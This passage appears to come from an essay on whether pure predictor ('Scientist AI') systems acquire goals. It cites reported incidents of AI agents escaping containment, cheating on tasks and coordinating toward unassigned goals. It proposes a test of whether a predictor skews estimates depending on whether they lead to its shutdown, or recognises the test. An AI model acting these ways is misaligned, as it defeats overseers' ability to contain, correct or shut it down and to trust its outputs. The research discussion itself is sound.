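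Whether training produces a system with such a neat division is an empirical question. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. These incidents are good evidence that agents can acquire unwanted aims, but we can infer much less from them about a system that has only ever learned to predict, and researchers haven't yet built a Scientist AI to test.

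Researchers could start with smaller predictors and with questions about the past, whose answers no prediction can change. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that the red button opened the door yesterday. In one version, a high estimate will lead the owner to keep the predictor running, and in the other, to shut it down. The evidence about the door is the same in both, so if the estimates consistently differ, something else is affecting them. If they match, the predictor may be disinterested, or it may have recognised the test.
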